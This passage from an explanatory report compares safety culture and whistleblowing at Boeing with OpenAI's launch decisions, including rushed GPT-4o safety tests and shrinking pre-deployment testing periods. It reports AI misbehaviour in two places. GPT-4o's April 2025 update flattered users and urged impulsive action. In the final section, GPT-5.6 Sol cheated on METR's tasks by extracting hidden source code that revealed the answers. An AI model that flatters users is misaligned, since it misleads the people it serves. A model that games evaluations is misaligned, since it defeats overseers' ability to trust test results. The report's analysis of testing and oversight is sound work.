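The list of 13 incidents adds little evidence. Pierson admitted that he could not compare the incident rate with other airplanes' rates. Seven involved jets that had first flown before April 2018, ahead of the worst months, and one was an engine failure in bad weather.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure admired Pierson but concluded in 2020 that there was "no evidence" the problems he identified had contributed to either crash.

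The manager could be right about conditions in the factory even if he is wrong that they contributed to the crashes. Fatigue and out-of-sequence work make a mistake more likely on every airplane built there, but they don't determine which airplane gets one, what the mistake is, or whether it ever matters. Inspectors catch most defects, and backup systems make many of the rest harmless. The flaw in MCAS was in the design, so even a perfectly assembled MAX had it, and Campbell would not have fixed it by stopping the line in June 2018.

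The crashes are therefore a poor test of Pierson's warning, but there is good evidence that the factory was in the state he described. Besides the Seattle Times's reporting, The Chronicle describes a 2018 FAA report which found that Boeing employees preparing electrical parts for the airplanes in Everett were under pressure to work too fast and had produced defective pieces. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX that Boeing had assembled at Renton, an accident much closer to the kind he had feared.

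Pierson got a congressional hearing by linking his warning to the crashes, but this also gave Boeing an easier claim to deny. Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower* quotes his main request, that the factory "needs to be closely investigated". That request did not depend on what had caused the crashes.

### Who could have stopped the line

Boeing argued that the case showed its commitment to listening to employees, since Pierson had briefed the head of the 737 program and the general counsel. He reached more senior people than the engineers who had doubts about MCAS, and there is no sign that anyone punished him for it, but none of the people he reached was required to make a decision about his warning.

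Campbell promised to have the defects analyzed but set no due date, and Pierson, the person most likely to follow up, retired two weeks later. The only deadlines Boeing had for answering him were two he set after retiring. The first led to a phone call, and the second got no response.

The people judging the warning also had a stake in the answer. Campbell was responsible for deliveries, and the lawyers had to protect Boeing, which faced enormous claims over Lion Air. The lawyers also relied on the production executives for their facts. Boeing complained that Pierson had not named a particular defect, but it should not have expected him to. He had asked for the study that might have found one, and only Boeing had the records.

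It was also unclear who had the authority to stop production. Pierson could recommend a stoppage but not order one, and Campbell, the most senior 737 executive at the factory, said that he couldn't order one either. The independent assessment Pierson requested from the board might have settled the question if whoever carried it out could also have halted production.

Boeing staff had been issuing the certificate that each new MAX needs before it can fly. After the crashes, the FAA took back this power, and an official told the December 2019 hearing that the agency would issue the certificates itself. Pierson asked Congress to go further by limiting factory working hours, putting FAA staff on every shift where workers could find them, and requiring Boeing to get the agency's approval before raising its production rate.

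## Boeing's Speak Up system and the 2024 door plug blowout

Pierson had to work out for himself whom to write to at Boeing. In 2019, after the two crashes, the company set up Speak Up, an online portal where employees can report safety and quality concerns confidentially. If Boeing's main fault had been the lack of such a channel, its managers should have acted on warnings sooner once the portal existed. The investigation of the January 2024 door plug blowout showed what happened to employees' reports in the factory Pierson had worried about.

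### How Speak Up works

Employees can use Speak Up to report doubts, anonymously if they wish, about the safety, quality or legal compliance of Boeing's products and services. Their reports go into the company's safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. According to Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024), the FAA approved this system in 2020, when such systems were still voluntary, and made them compulsory for manufacturers in 2024.

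For about five years, Speak Up's weak point was how Boeing handled reports after employees filed them. The Wall Street Journal's *Boeing's Internal Safety Plan* reported that Boeing could assign an investigation to the direct manager of the employee who filed the report. Employees saw the system as opaque and risky because their supervisors might ignore or resent a report. Boeing described its remedies in its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report*.

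| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Sometimes the reporter's direct manager | Someone other than the direct manager |
| What the reporter hears | Often nothing about the outcome | Status updates and a private page for tracking reports |
| Identity | Confidential or anonymous, but many employees doubted it | The same promise, with training for everyone who handles reports |

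The Radical Compliance blog post *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* called the changes solid steps, because employees need to feel safe and to believe that management will act. It also called it troubling that Boeing had not already built these changes into the system.

Boeing calls the new investigator a third party, but that person still works for Boeing and may report to the same executive as the manager in question. Union members in Washington state, where Boeing builds the 737, have a stronger safeguard because a committee with members from the company, the machinists' union and the FAA reviews certain safety reports they file.

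Anonymity probably protects some workers less than others, because a report about a rare job on one part of the airplane could come from only a few people, while a report about a common tool could come from thousands.

### What employees told the expert panel

The expert panel that Congress required in the 2020 Act included specialists from NASA and the FAA itself. It began work in March 2023, ten months before the blowout. Its members had to judge whether Boeing's procedures encouraged a good safety culture, and whether the company could make reasonable decisions about the work the FAA delegated to it. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and the results of seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, and conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and with people ranging from line workers to a Boeing director.

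The FAA published the panel's 27 findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Most of them include no numbers, so it is hard to know how common each complaint was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews, and some panel members thought the employees treated the exercise as an audit. This would more likely have made people guarded than critical.

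Employees told the panel that they did not know which of Boeing's reporting systems to use, or when. They preferred to tell their manager rather than use any of them, including Speak Up. That is sensible for a worker who trusts the manager and wants a quick answer, but the panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved concerns raised this way. Even a warning given to a sympathetic manager could be lost, much as Pierson's request for a study of defects was.

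Employees also distrusted Speak Up's anonymity, and Boeing did not consistently tell them what had come of their reports. Managers who decided on pay, promotions and discipline could investigate reports, including those from people below them in their own reporting chain. The panel found that some employees hesitated to report safety concerns for fear of retaliation. Some authorized representatives described unrequested reassignments and changes in their bosses' behavior, in addition to the worries about pay and furlough ranking.

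Boeing had been promoting the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel observed that speaking got plenty of attention, with "little or no attention given to Seek or Listen". The panel also found that Boeing had detailed procedures for judging product safety decisions but none for identifying which business decisions affected safety. Product safety accounted for about 4 percent of the annual bonus that executives earned for 2022.

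Panel members later told reporters that about 95 percent of the employees they interviewed did not know who Boeing's chief safety officer was, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. A worker can report a problem without knowing that name, but would need it if the ordinary process failed.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all of them and said it was tracking their completion (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). By 2025, Boeing described each of its responses as complete or substantially underway.

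### Four missing bolts

Some 737s have an extra emergency exit on each side toward the back of the cabin. Airlines that install fewer seats don't need the exit, so a panel called a door plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, fills the opening. Four bolts keep the plug from sliding upward and off the fittings that hold it in place.

On January 5, 2024, the left door plug came off Alaska Airlines flight 1282 as the airplane climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely with all 177 people on board. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concluded that the four bolts that secure the plug had been missing since before Boeing delivered the airplane. The plug had moved upward by fractions of an inch on earlier flights until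 it came loose.

Investigators traced the missing bolts back to five damaged rivets in the frame beside the plug. Boeing staff at Renton found the damage on September 1, 2023. Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that had built the fuselage, kept a repair crew at the factory. On September 6 a mechanic working for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but a Boeing inspector found they had only been painted over. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the airplane with another one. After the inspection, Spirit proposed accepting the damage, but Boeing refused.

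Boeing's inspectors did their job well here, but the repair took more than two weeks. Meanwhile, the airplane kept moving down the production line unrepaired, which meant the same kind of out-of-sequence work that had alarmed Pierson in 2018. By September 17 the airplane had reached the last of the line's ten positions, and the dispute had gone to a third level of management.

To replace the rivets, Spirit's crew needed Boeing staff to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this, so that later workers would know what to put back and inspectors would know what to check. Someone noted this requirement in the log that staff used to track the repair: "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." According to the next morning's entry, a mechanic was opening the door. Investigators found no removal record.

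Only one member of the 24-person door team had long experience with door plugs. That worker had spent about 25 years on 737 doors and was on leave that day and the next. A team lead told investigators that when the manager asked him to open the plug, he replied that it would take special tools. He did not have them and had never opened a plug. None of the Boeing or Spirit staff who gave statements said they knew who had opened it.

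Someone closed the plug the following evening, when no one from the door team was on duty. At about 6:39 p.m., during a discussion about how to finish the cabin interior, an employee sent colleagues a photograph of the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible positions. A day later, an inspector signed off on the job after checking that the paperwork for the rivets was complete. She did not look at the airplane, and wall panels already covered the plug.

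Most of the people who could have prevented the accident did not know that anything was wrong, so this failure differed from the MCAS cases. The log entry was the closest thing to a warning. It was correct, but it could work only if whoever opened the plug had read it or already knew the rule.

The role of schedule pressure is less clear. Several production workers mentioned pressure to investigators, but most considered it a normal part of the job, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. Workers had reason to be careful about what they said after such an accident, and the decision to keep the airplane moving put the schedule ahead of finishing the repair. But the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed.

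Most of the workers interviewed knew about Speak Up, but few had used it or the other formal channels. Most were comfortable taking concerns to their managers. A few doubted that a report would achieve anything or worried that it would reflect badly on them. One manager feared reprisals for reporting problems. The door team lead did not believe the reporting systems were anonymous, and felt that he had suffered reprisals after the accident as Boeing tried to find out who had opened the plug.

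In June 2024 Boeing's senior vice president of quality told reporters that the crew that moves finished airplanes out of the factory had closed the plug. At an NTSB hearing that August, she agreed that the interviews had not established who closed it. The NTSB had already cut off Boeing's access to new investigative information because the company had released details without permission. Blaming a crew in public on incomplete evidence cannot have helped Boeing's effort to persuade its workers that it would treat honest mistakes fairly.

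### Thirty-five reports about one procedure

Boeing had known for years that workers struggled with the procedure for removing parts. By 2023, it was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than guidance on when to create a removal record. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. One vice president told investigators that whenever the company found people not following the procedure, it added a clarification, which gradually made the procedure more complex. The procedure came up in 16 regulatory compliance cases between 2018 and 2023, seven of which the FAA had raised.

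The NTSB found that Boeing had also received 35 Speak Up reports from employees about the procedure between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing had investigated and closed 25 and was still working on the other ten. Some of the 35 may have come after the blowout, since the period extends more than three months past it.

Speak Up seems to have worked in these cases, in that workers used it and investigators read their reports. The problem was Boeing's remedies. From 2020 to 2023, it emailed staff 12 "quality alerts" about the procedure. One, on July 24, 2023, reminded all employees to document the removal of parts. Eight weeks later, someone opened the plug without documenting it. Boeing had begun a formal risk assessment of removals in June, but was still working on it when the accident happened. Boeing began a serious effort to simplify the instructions only in February or March of 2024.

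In the MCAS emails, colleagues answered an engineer's doubts quickly and wrongly. Here Boeing accepted that the problem was real, but kept telling people to follow instructions that many of them found hard to follow. A confidential channel could not fix that, because someone with authority over the procedure had to read the reports together, decide that reminders were not working, and rewrite the procedure.

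Experienced workers had also used Speak Up to warn that newer colleagues needed more training. Boeing had stopped hiring after the crashes, lost many older workers during the pandemic, and then recruited quickly, often from outside manufacturing. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to between 25 and 30 percent. The senior vice president of quality did not know of any risk assessment of this change. Four of the five door workers investigators interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors.

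In Boeing's favor, its records included 62 earlier occasions since 2018 when employees had documented opening or removing a plug, so it was possible to follow the procedure. But the records could not show how many times employees had opened a plug without documenting it.

The FAA had also missed the pattern. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors listed 68 alleged violations at Renton but did not cite the removal procedure by name in any of them. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

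### Accounts to the Senate

Some employees took their complaints to Congress instead. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, testified before the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in April 2024. He said that workers had forced sections of the 787 fuselage together without properly filling the gaps, which could weaken the airplane over years of flying. He said that when he raised this inside the company, managers told him not to create delays, and Boeing later moved him to another program.

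Boeing called Salehpour's claims about the 787's structure inaccurate and said that extensive testing had found no fatigue problem. The gaps he described did exist, and Boeing had stopped delivering most 787s for more than a year from 2021 because of small gaps in the fuselage. The hearing could not settle whether they were dangerous, and the FAA was investigating his claims at the time.

Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton, alleged in an account the subcommittee published in June that the factory had lost track of hundreds of faulty parts, some of which had probably ended up on airplanes, and that Boeing had hidden others from FAA inspectors. Boeing said it was reviewing the claims and that it encouraged employees to report concerns. The NTSB later described internal audits of the 737 line that found poor control of parts in 2021 and parts without proper identification in 2022.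 These audits support Mohawk's claim about lost parts, but not his claim that Boeing hid parts from the FAA.

Calhoun, by then Boeing's chief executive, appeared before the subcommittee on June 18. Blumenthal asked how many people the company had fired for retaliating against whistleblowers. Calhoun did not have a number but said he knew it happened.

Boeing could also point to a case that went well. Rogelberg (2024) reported in Fortune that the head of the 787 program praised an employee for speaking up about a required test on the airplane. Boeing learned that some workers had recorded tests they never carried out, and it told the FAA, which opened an investigation. However, it is easier for a company to praise a report about workers skipping tests than one about managers putting the schedule first.

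The same article reports that SPEEA, the union for Boeing's engineers, had accused the company of retaliating against two engineers who acted for the FAA. Boeing said the allegations were unsubstantiated. Ray Goforth, the union's executive director, said Boeing had hidden its report on the allegations from the FAA and failed to share it with the union, as federal law required. If he was right, the people best placed to challenge Boeing's conclusion could not see the evidence for it.

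### More trust or more problems?

Boeing presents the growth in Speak Up reports as evidence that its culture has improved, but it has published few numbers about the system. Its 2025 safety report charts the number of Speak Up reports per year from 2021 to 2024 without putting figures on the bars.

| Period | What Boeing reported | If 2023 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2024 | "Thousands" of reports in total | Unknown |
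| January and February 2024 | Up more than 500% on the same months of 2023 | Unknown |
| All of 2024 | Up 220% on 2023 | 320 |
| All of 2025 | "Nearly quadrupled" since 2023 | Just under 400 |

The last figure comes from a web page where Boeing attributes the increase to "growing trust in the process". The trade magazine FlightGlobal more cautiously called the 2024 increase a potential sign of a better safety culture. Some news reports described the 500 percent figure as growth over a whole year, which made it look larger than it was.

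The first surge in reports came in the weeks after the blowout, when the expert panel was still finding that managers might investigate reports from their own staff, so trust in the redesigned system can't explain it. Boeing was urging employees to report problems, and the accident was all over the news. Some of the new reports may have been old worries that workers now had a reason to write down. Others may have been concerns that workers would previously have mentioned to a manager, in which case Boeing got a written record of something it would have heard anyway.

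A sudden increase in defects can't explain most of it either, because Boeing's factories are unlikely to have had six times as many problems in early 2024 as a year before. But experienced workers' reports of poorly trained colleagues suggest that some problems really were growing.

The later figures are more encouraging. If the 2023 reports were spread evenly through the year, Boeing received at most about 2.6 times as many reports per month from March to December 2024 as in 2023. That is well below the peak but still a large and lasting increase, and reporting rose again in 2025, by up to a quarter. Employees who thought Speak Up was useless or dangerous would probably have gone back to ignoring it.

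Boeing also had an interest in a favorable reading of the 500 percent figure. It released the figure shortly before its May 30 deadline to give the FAA a report required for raising production, according to Fox Business' *Boeing employees' safety, quality concerns surge dramatically in wake of incidents*.

Better data would help separate the explanations. If investigators confirmed the same share of reports as the total rose, employees had probably been keeping quiet about many real problems. If fewer people chose to remain anonymous, that would suggest greater trust. Boeing already publishes some figures of this kind for its separate ethics line. Its *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) lists 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025, of which 3,324 contained enough information to investigate, and gives a substantiation rate of 42 percent. The most useful figures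 for Speak Up would be how often a report led Boeing to change the work and how long that took, which would have exposed the trouble with the removal procedure well before 2024.

In surveys of the employees who act for the FAA, the proportion who said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. These figures are better evidence than Boeing's 2016 survey because an outside company ran the surveys with FAA oversight and about two-thirds of the more than 900 employees replied. More than 50 people still reported interference in the 2024 survey, and a single case had contributed to the $3.1 million fine.

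The most plausible reading is that Boeing's employees became much more willing to file reports, first because of the blowout and later partly because the system improved. This is good news, but the 35 reports about removals show that Boeing can receive many warnings and still fail to fix the problem.

### Boeing in 2026

After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX airplanes a month and said it would not allow more until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. Pierson had asked Congress for something very similar in 2019. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing delivered 600 commercial airplanes that year, the most since 2018, according to MyNorthwest, and was still working with the FAA on further increases in November 2026. The limit gave an outside regulator power over the factory's pace, and no one who heard Pierson's warning had been willing to use such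 power.

Boeing simplified its instructions for removing parts, retrained production staff, and set conditions that an airplane must meet before moving down the line, so that less unfinished work moves with it. It also bought Spirit AeroSystems in 2025, which should make disputes like the one over the rivets easier to settle. Boeing's new random audits check documented removals in areas where workers often remove parts. The door plug opening was undocumented and rare, so these audits would probably have missed it, although Boeing has also increased its other inspections.

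Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) reports that Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, told a conference in Montreal on November 10, 2026 that relying only on dashboards and reports "is where you might get disconnected". He said difficult information usually comes up first on the factory floor, and that employees who feel heard, respected and "protected" will keep reporting. Employees also told the expert panel that they preferred to speak to their managers. This makes how individual managers behave more important than the design of the portal.

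The day before Ruhmann spoke, Boeing's commercial division announced that it would cut 5 percent of its workforce because output was rising more slowly than planned. Workers considering whether to report a problem during job cuts have an obvious reason to worry that doing so could get them laid off.

Boeing says on its website that it does not retaliate against employees who speak up, and cites its policy against retaliation. Calhoun's answer to the Senate was more believable. A company with 182,000 workers can't guarantee that no manager will ever punish someone for a report, and Boeing would be more convincing if it published how many retaliation complaints it had received and upheld. The same page quotes Ruhmann as saying of safety and schedule, "You're not trading the two." He is right over the long run, since making a removal record would have delayed Boeing far less than the blowout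 did, but a manager with a late airplane does have to choose between them that day.

Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Wisk Aero, the Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless air taxi, alleges that the company reduced software testing the FAA required in order to meet a 2025 flight deadline. She says Wisk fired her weeks after she reported this internally for the second time. She is suing in a California court for wrongful termination and discrimination, according to *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026). These are allegations, and Wisk may have had other reasons for dismissing her. Boeing's sustainability report lists the first flight of Wisk's latest aircraft among its achievements for 2025. If O'Neill can prove her case, it would be a clearer example of schedule pressure and retaliation than almost anything in the record of the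 MAX, and it would have happened after Boeing's reforms.

In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general announced a review of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* on the German aviation site airliners.de. The review will cover the FAA's recently revised method for deciding where the risks are. Under the earlier method, Boeing's main factories always received the highest risk rating because of their size, and the inspectors the NTSB interviewed did not know how the method chose particular areas for them to examine. The inspector general could usefully test whether the new method would have sent inspectors to the removal procedure.

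## OpenAI's GPT-4o: the 2024 launch and the 2025 update

Unlike Boeing with the MAX, OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to release GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. Some employees objected to how the company rushed the safety tests before the launch, and some testers had doubts about an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI went ahead both times. It later publicly explained why it had overruled the testers, so that decision is easier to follow than most of Boeing's.

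### One week of tests

In 2023 OpenAI was one of more than a dozen companies that promised the White House they would test new models for dangers before release. That October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a preparedness team to study catastrophic risks, which the company defined as events that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. The team's work includes checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. GPT-4o was the first major release on which OpenAI could use the new tests.

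OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date for GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet the date. Testers fitted them into a single week, although employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three sources, who all asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation.

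OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team was rethinking its whole approach and had agreed not to do it that way again.

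Both sides therefore accept that the tests took one week and that the schedule was tight. The party, like the countdown clocks in Boeing's conference room, proves little, because companies have to plan launch events in advance. None of the Post's sources alleged that the tests had missed a danger, and many of the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. They complained that OpenAI had treated its new safety process as an afterthought. The complaint is fair even if the model was safe, since people who assume they know a test's result are more likely to overlook a surprising one.

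The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is a plan it made in April. The preparedness team member saw that time would be short and spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

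The fallback was a good idea because it would have let OpenAI's leaders act on a bad result without missing their date. A Boeing manager who came to doubt MCAS in 2016 would have had to either accept the software or delay the airplane. But someone at OpenAI still had to recognize a bad result in time, and the team had warned the company's Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results.

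Besides the catastrophic-risk tests, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes red-teaming by more than 100 outside specialists from 29 countries, who worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. The model launched on May 13, about six weeks before they finished, so their last findings came too late to affect the decision to release it. However, OpenAI initially held back some of the model's multimedia features to continue its safety work.

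Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on risks from far more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". When five senators questioned the company that summer, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told them it was dedicated to rigorous safety protocols at every stage and that employees had ways to raise concerns, NDTV reported. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky to deploy, a more serious charge than the Post's sources made. OpenAI had by then promised to allow more time for the tests.

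### The April 2025 update

By April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch. The update it completed on April 25 made the model sycophantic, so that it sought users' approval at the expense of honest or useful answers. It praised bad ideas. For example, it told one user that a cafe serving soggy cereal had potential as a business. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

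*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, explains how the 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic. In reinforcement learning, one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

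Before an update, OpenAI scored the model on skills such as math and coding, ran safety evaluations, and had experienced staff try it out in sessions the company called "vibe checks". It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

The scored tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that users preferred the new version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

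The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that none of its hands-on testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy. It said some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, three employees said that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both accounts could be true if the testers discussed the problem among themselves but left it out of their formal feedback. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI's post-mortem understated how clear the warning was.

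OpenAI wrote that it had to choose whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It said that it launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and that this was "the wrong call".

Users began complaining at once. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

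### Why the testers lost

OpenAI's rule for what could stop a launch did not cover testers' doubts. Only the safety evaluations were "blocking", meaning that a model had to pass them, and they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might cause. The company also measured faults such as hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception, but mainly to track its progress. The launch process had no test for sycophancy. Testers could report that the model felt wrong, but no rule set how many had to agree, or how strongly they had to feel it, before the company would delay a launch.

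The people making the decision therefore had to weigh a few colleagues' impressions against measured user ratings. Good ratings make a launch easy to defend, and a manager who delays one because colleagues feel uneasy has much less evidence to point to. Managers therefore tend to go with the ratings unless someone has decided in advance what those colleagues are allowed to stop.

The A/B test result was also weaker evidence than it looked. The test measured whether users liked the model's answers, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well because of that flaw. The testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' approval or on a list of known problems, which made their disagreement with the other results more informative. OpenAI reached the same conclusion, writing that the testers' assessments had picked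 up a blind spot in its other measurements.

OpenAI had some reason to release the update, since experienced testers probably dislike some harmless changes too, and a company that stopped every update because someone found the tone odd would rarely release anything. But it could have waited a few days and tried to measure what the testers disliked. Its rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems. Boeing missed a similar chance in June 2016, when engineers worried about false sensor readings and their colleagues settled the matter in a meeting without further flight tests.

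OpenAI did not mention a deadline in either post-mortem, so the 2025 update was not clearly a case of schedule pressure. The commercial pressure came through usage metrics. By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure, and Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Turley was responsible for getting people to use the product, much as Forkner was responsible for avoiding simulator training for pilots, although nothing suggests that Turley hid anything.

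### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its first list of remedies on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It said it would train the model away from flattery, let more users test updates before release, and offer a choice of personalities. Three days later it made more specific promises:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good.
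- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other tests.
- In some cases it would run an "alpha" phase with users who volunteered to try a model early.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about blocking a launch is the most important, since it would have changed the rule that let OpenAI override its testers. It is also the hardest to check, because outsiders rarely learn of updates that OpenAI held back over testers' objections.

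The evidence that the product changed is stronger. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. By that autumn users could also choose the chatbot's personality.

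OpenAI now blocks some models because of how they behave. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra-based models had to pass new alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, before staff could use them widely as coding agents. This rule was stricter than any OpenAI applied to GPT-4o's personality. But OpenAI adopted it because Astra had dangerous hacking abilities, and after a security incident involving another company, Hugging Face, so it doesn't show that a tester's unease about tone would now stop an update. The same system card reports tests of emotional reliance for users under 18, a problem closer to the one in April 2025.

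The commercial incentive also remained after the reforms. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and argues that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is surely true of most users, but the company used the same kind of evidence to justify releasing HH.

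### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, two weeks before the flattering update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports six months of testing for GPT-4, released in 2023, and days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," said one person who was testing o3, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

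Another tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. This is the best argument for long tests, although testers may have spent part of that time working out how to test such a model.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had promised to test versions of its models customized for misuse, such as making a virus spread more easily, but might not be doing this for its most capable models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested earlier versions of a model, called "checkpoints", and then released a later one. An evaluation can be outdated by the time of release as a result, as Boeing's certification documents were when they still described an earlier, weaker version of MCAS.

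OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated many of its tests, and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The Decoder reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, thought the company had struck the right balance between speed and care. Automation reasonably explains faster scoring of known tests, but it helps less with finding a danger nobody has written a test for. Sycophancy turned out to be such a problem two weeks later.

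Published figures allow a partial check on the Financial Times's reporting. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and outside testers had disclosed. Miclchen used Claude for the research and spot-checked the results. Most of the figures for OpenAI come from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own.

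| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
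| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

These figures support the claim that testing time has fallen a lot since GPT-4, but not that it is still falling. METR had longer with o3 than with either of the two earlier models, so not every o3 tester had only "days". From late 2024 to April 2026, the disclosed periods for OpenAI's models varied between about one and three weeks. The table excludes the time OpenAI's own staff spent on tests, and the sample may not be typical because many companies never disclose how long outsiders had.

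Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. Every testing period in the table is shorter. GPT-5's came closest because METR received the first version four weeks before the release, but METR's evaluation took only three weeks.

Anthropic's schedule could be as short as OpenAI's. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this in its system card and released the model. As an outside tester, Apollo was in a stronger position than a Boeing representative with a manager to please, but neither had the power to stop the product.

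### Testing in 2026

More time would not have solved some of the problems that testers faced in 2026. That June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated on many tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded from other evidence that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR did not state how long it had worked on the evaluation.

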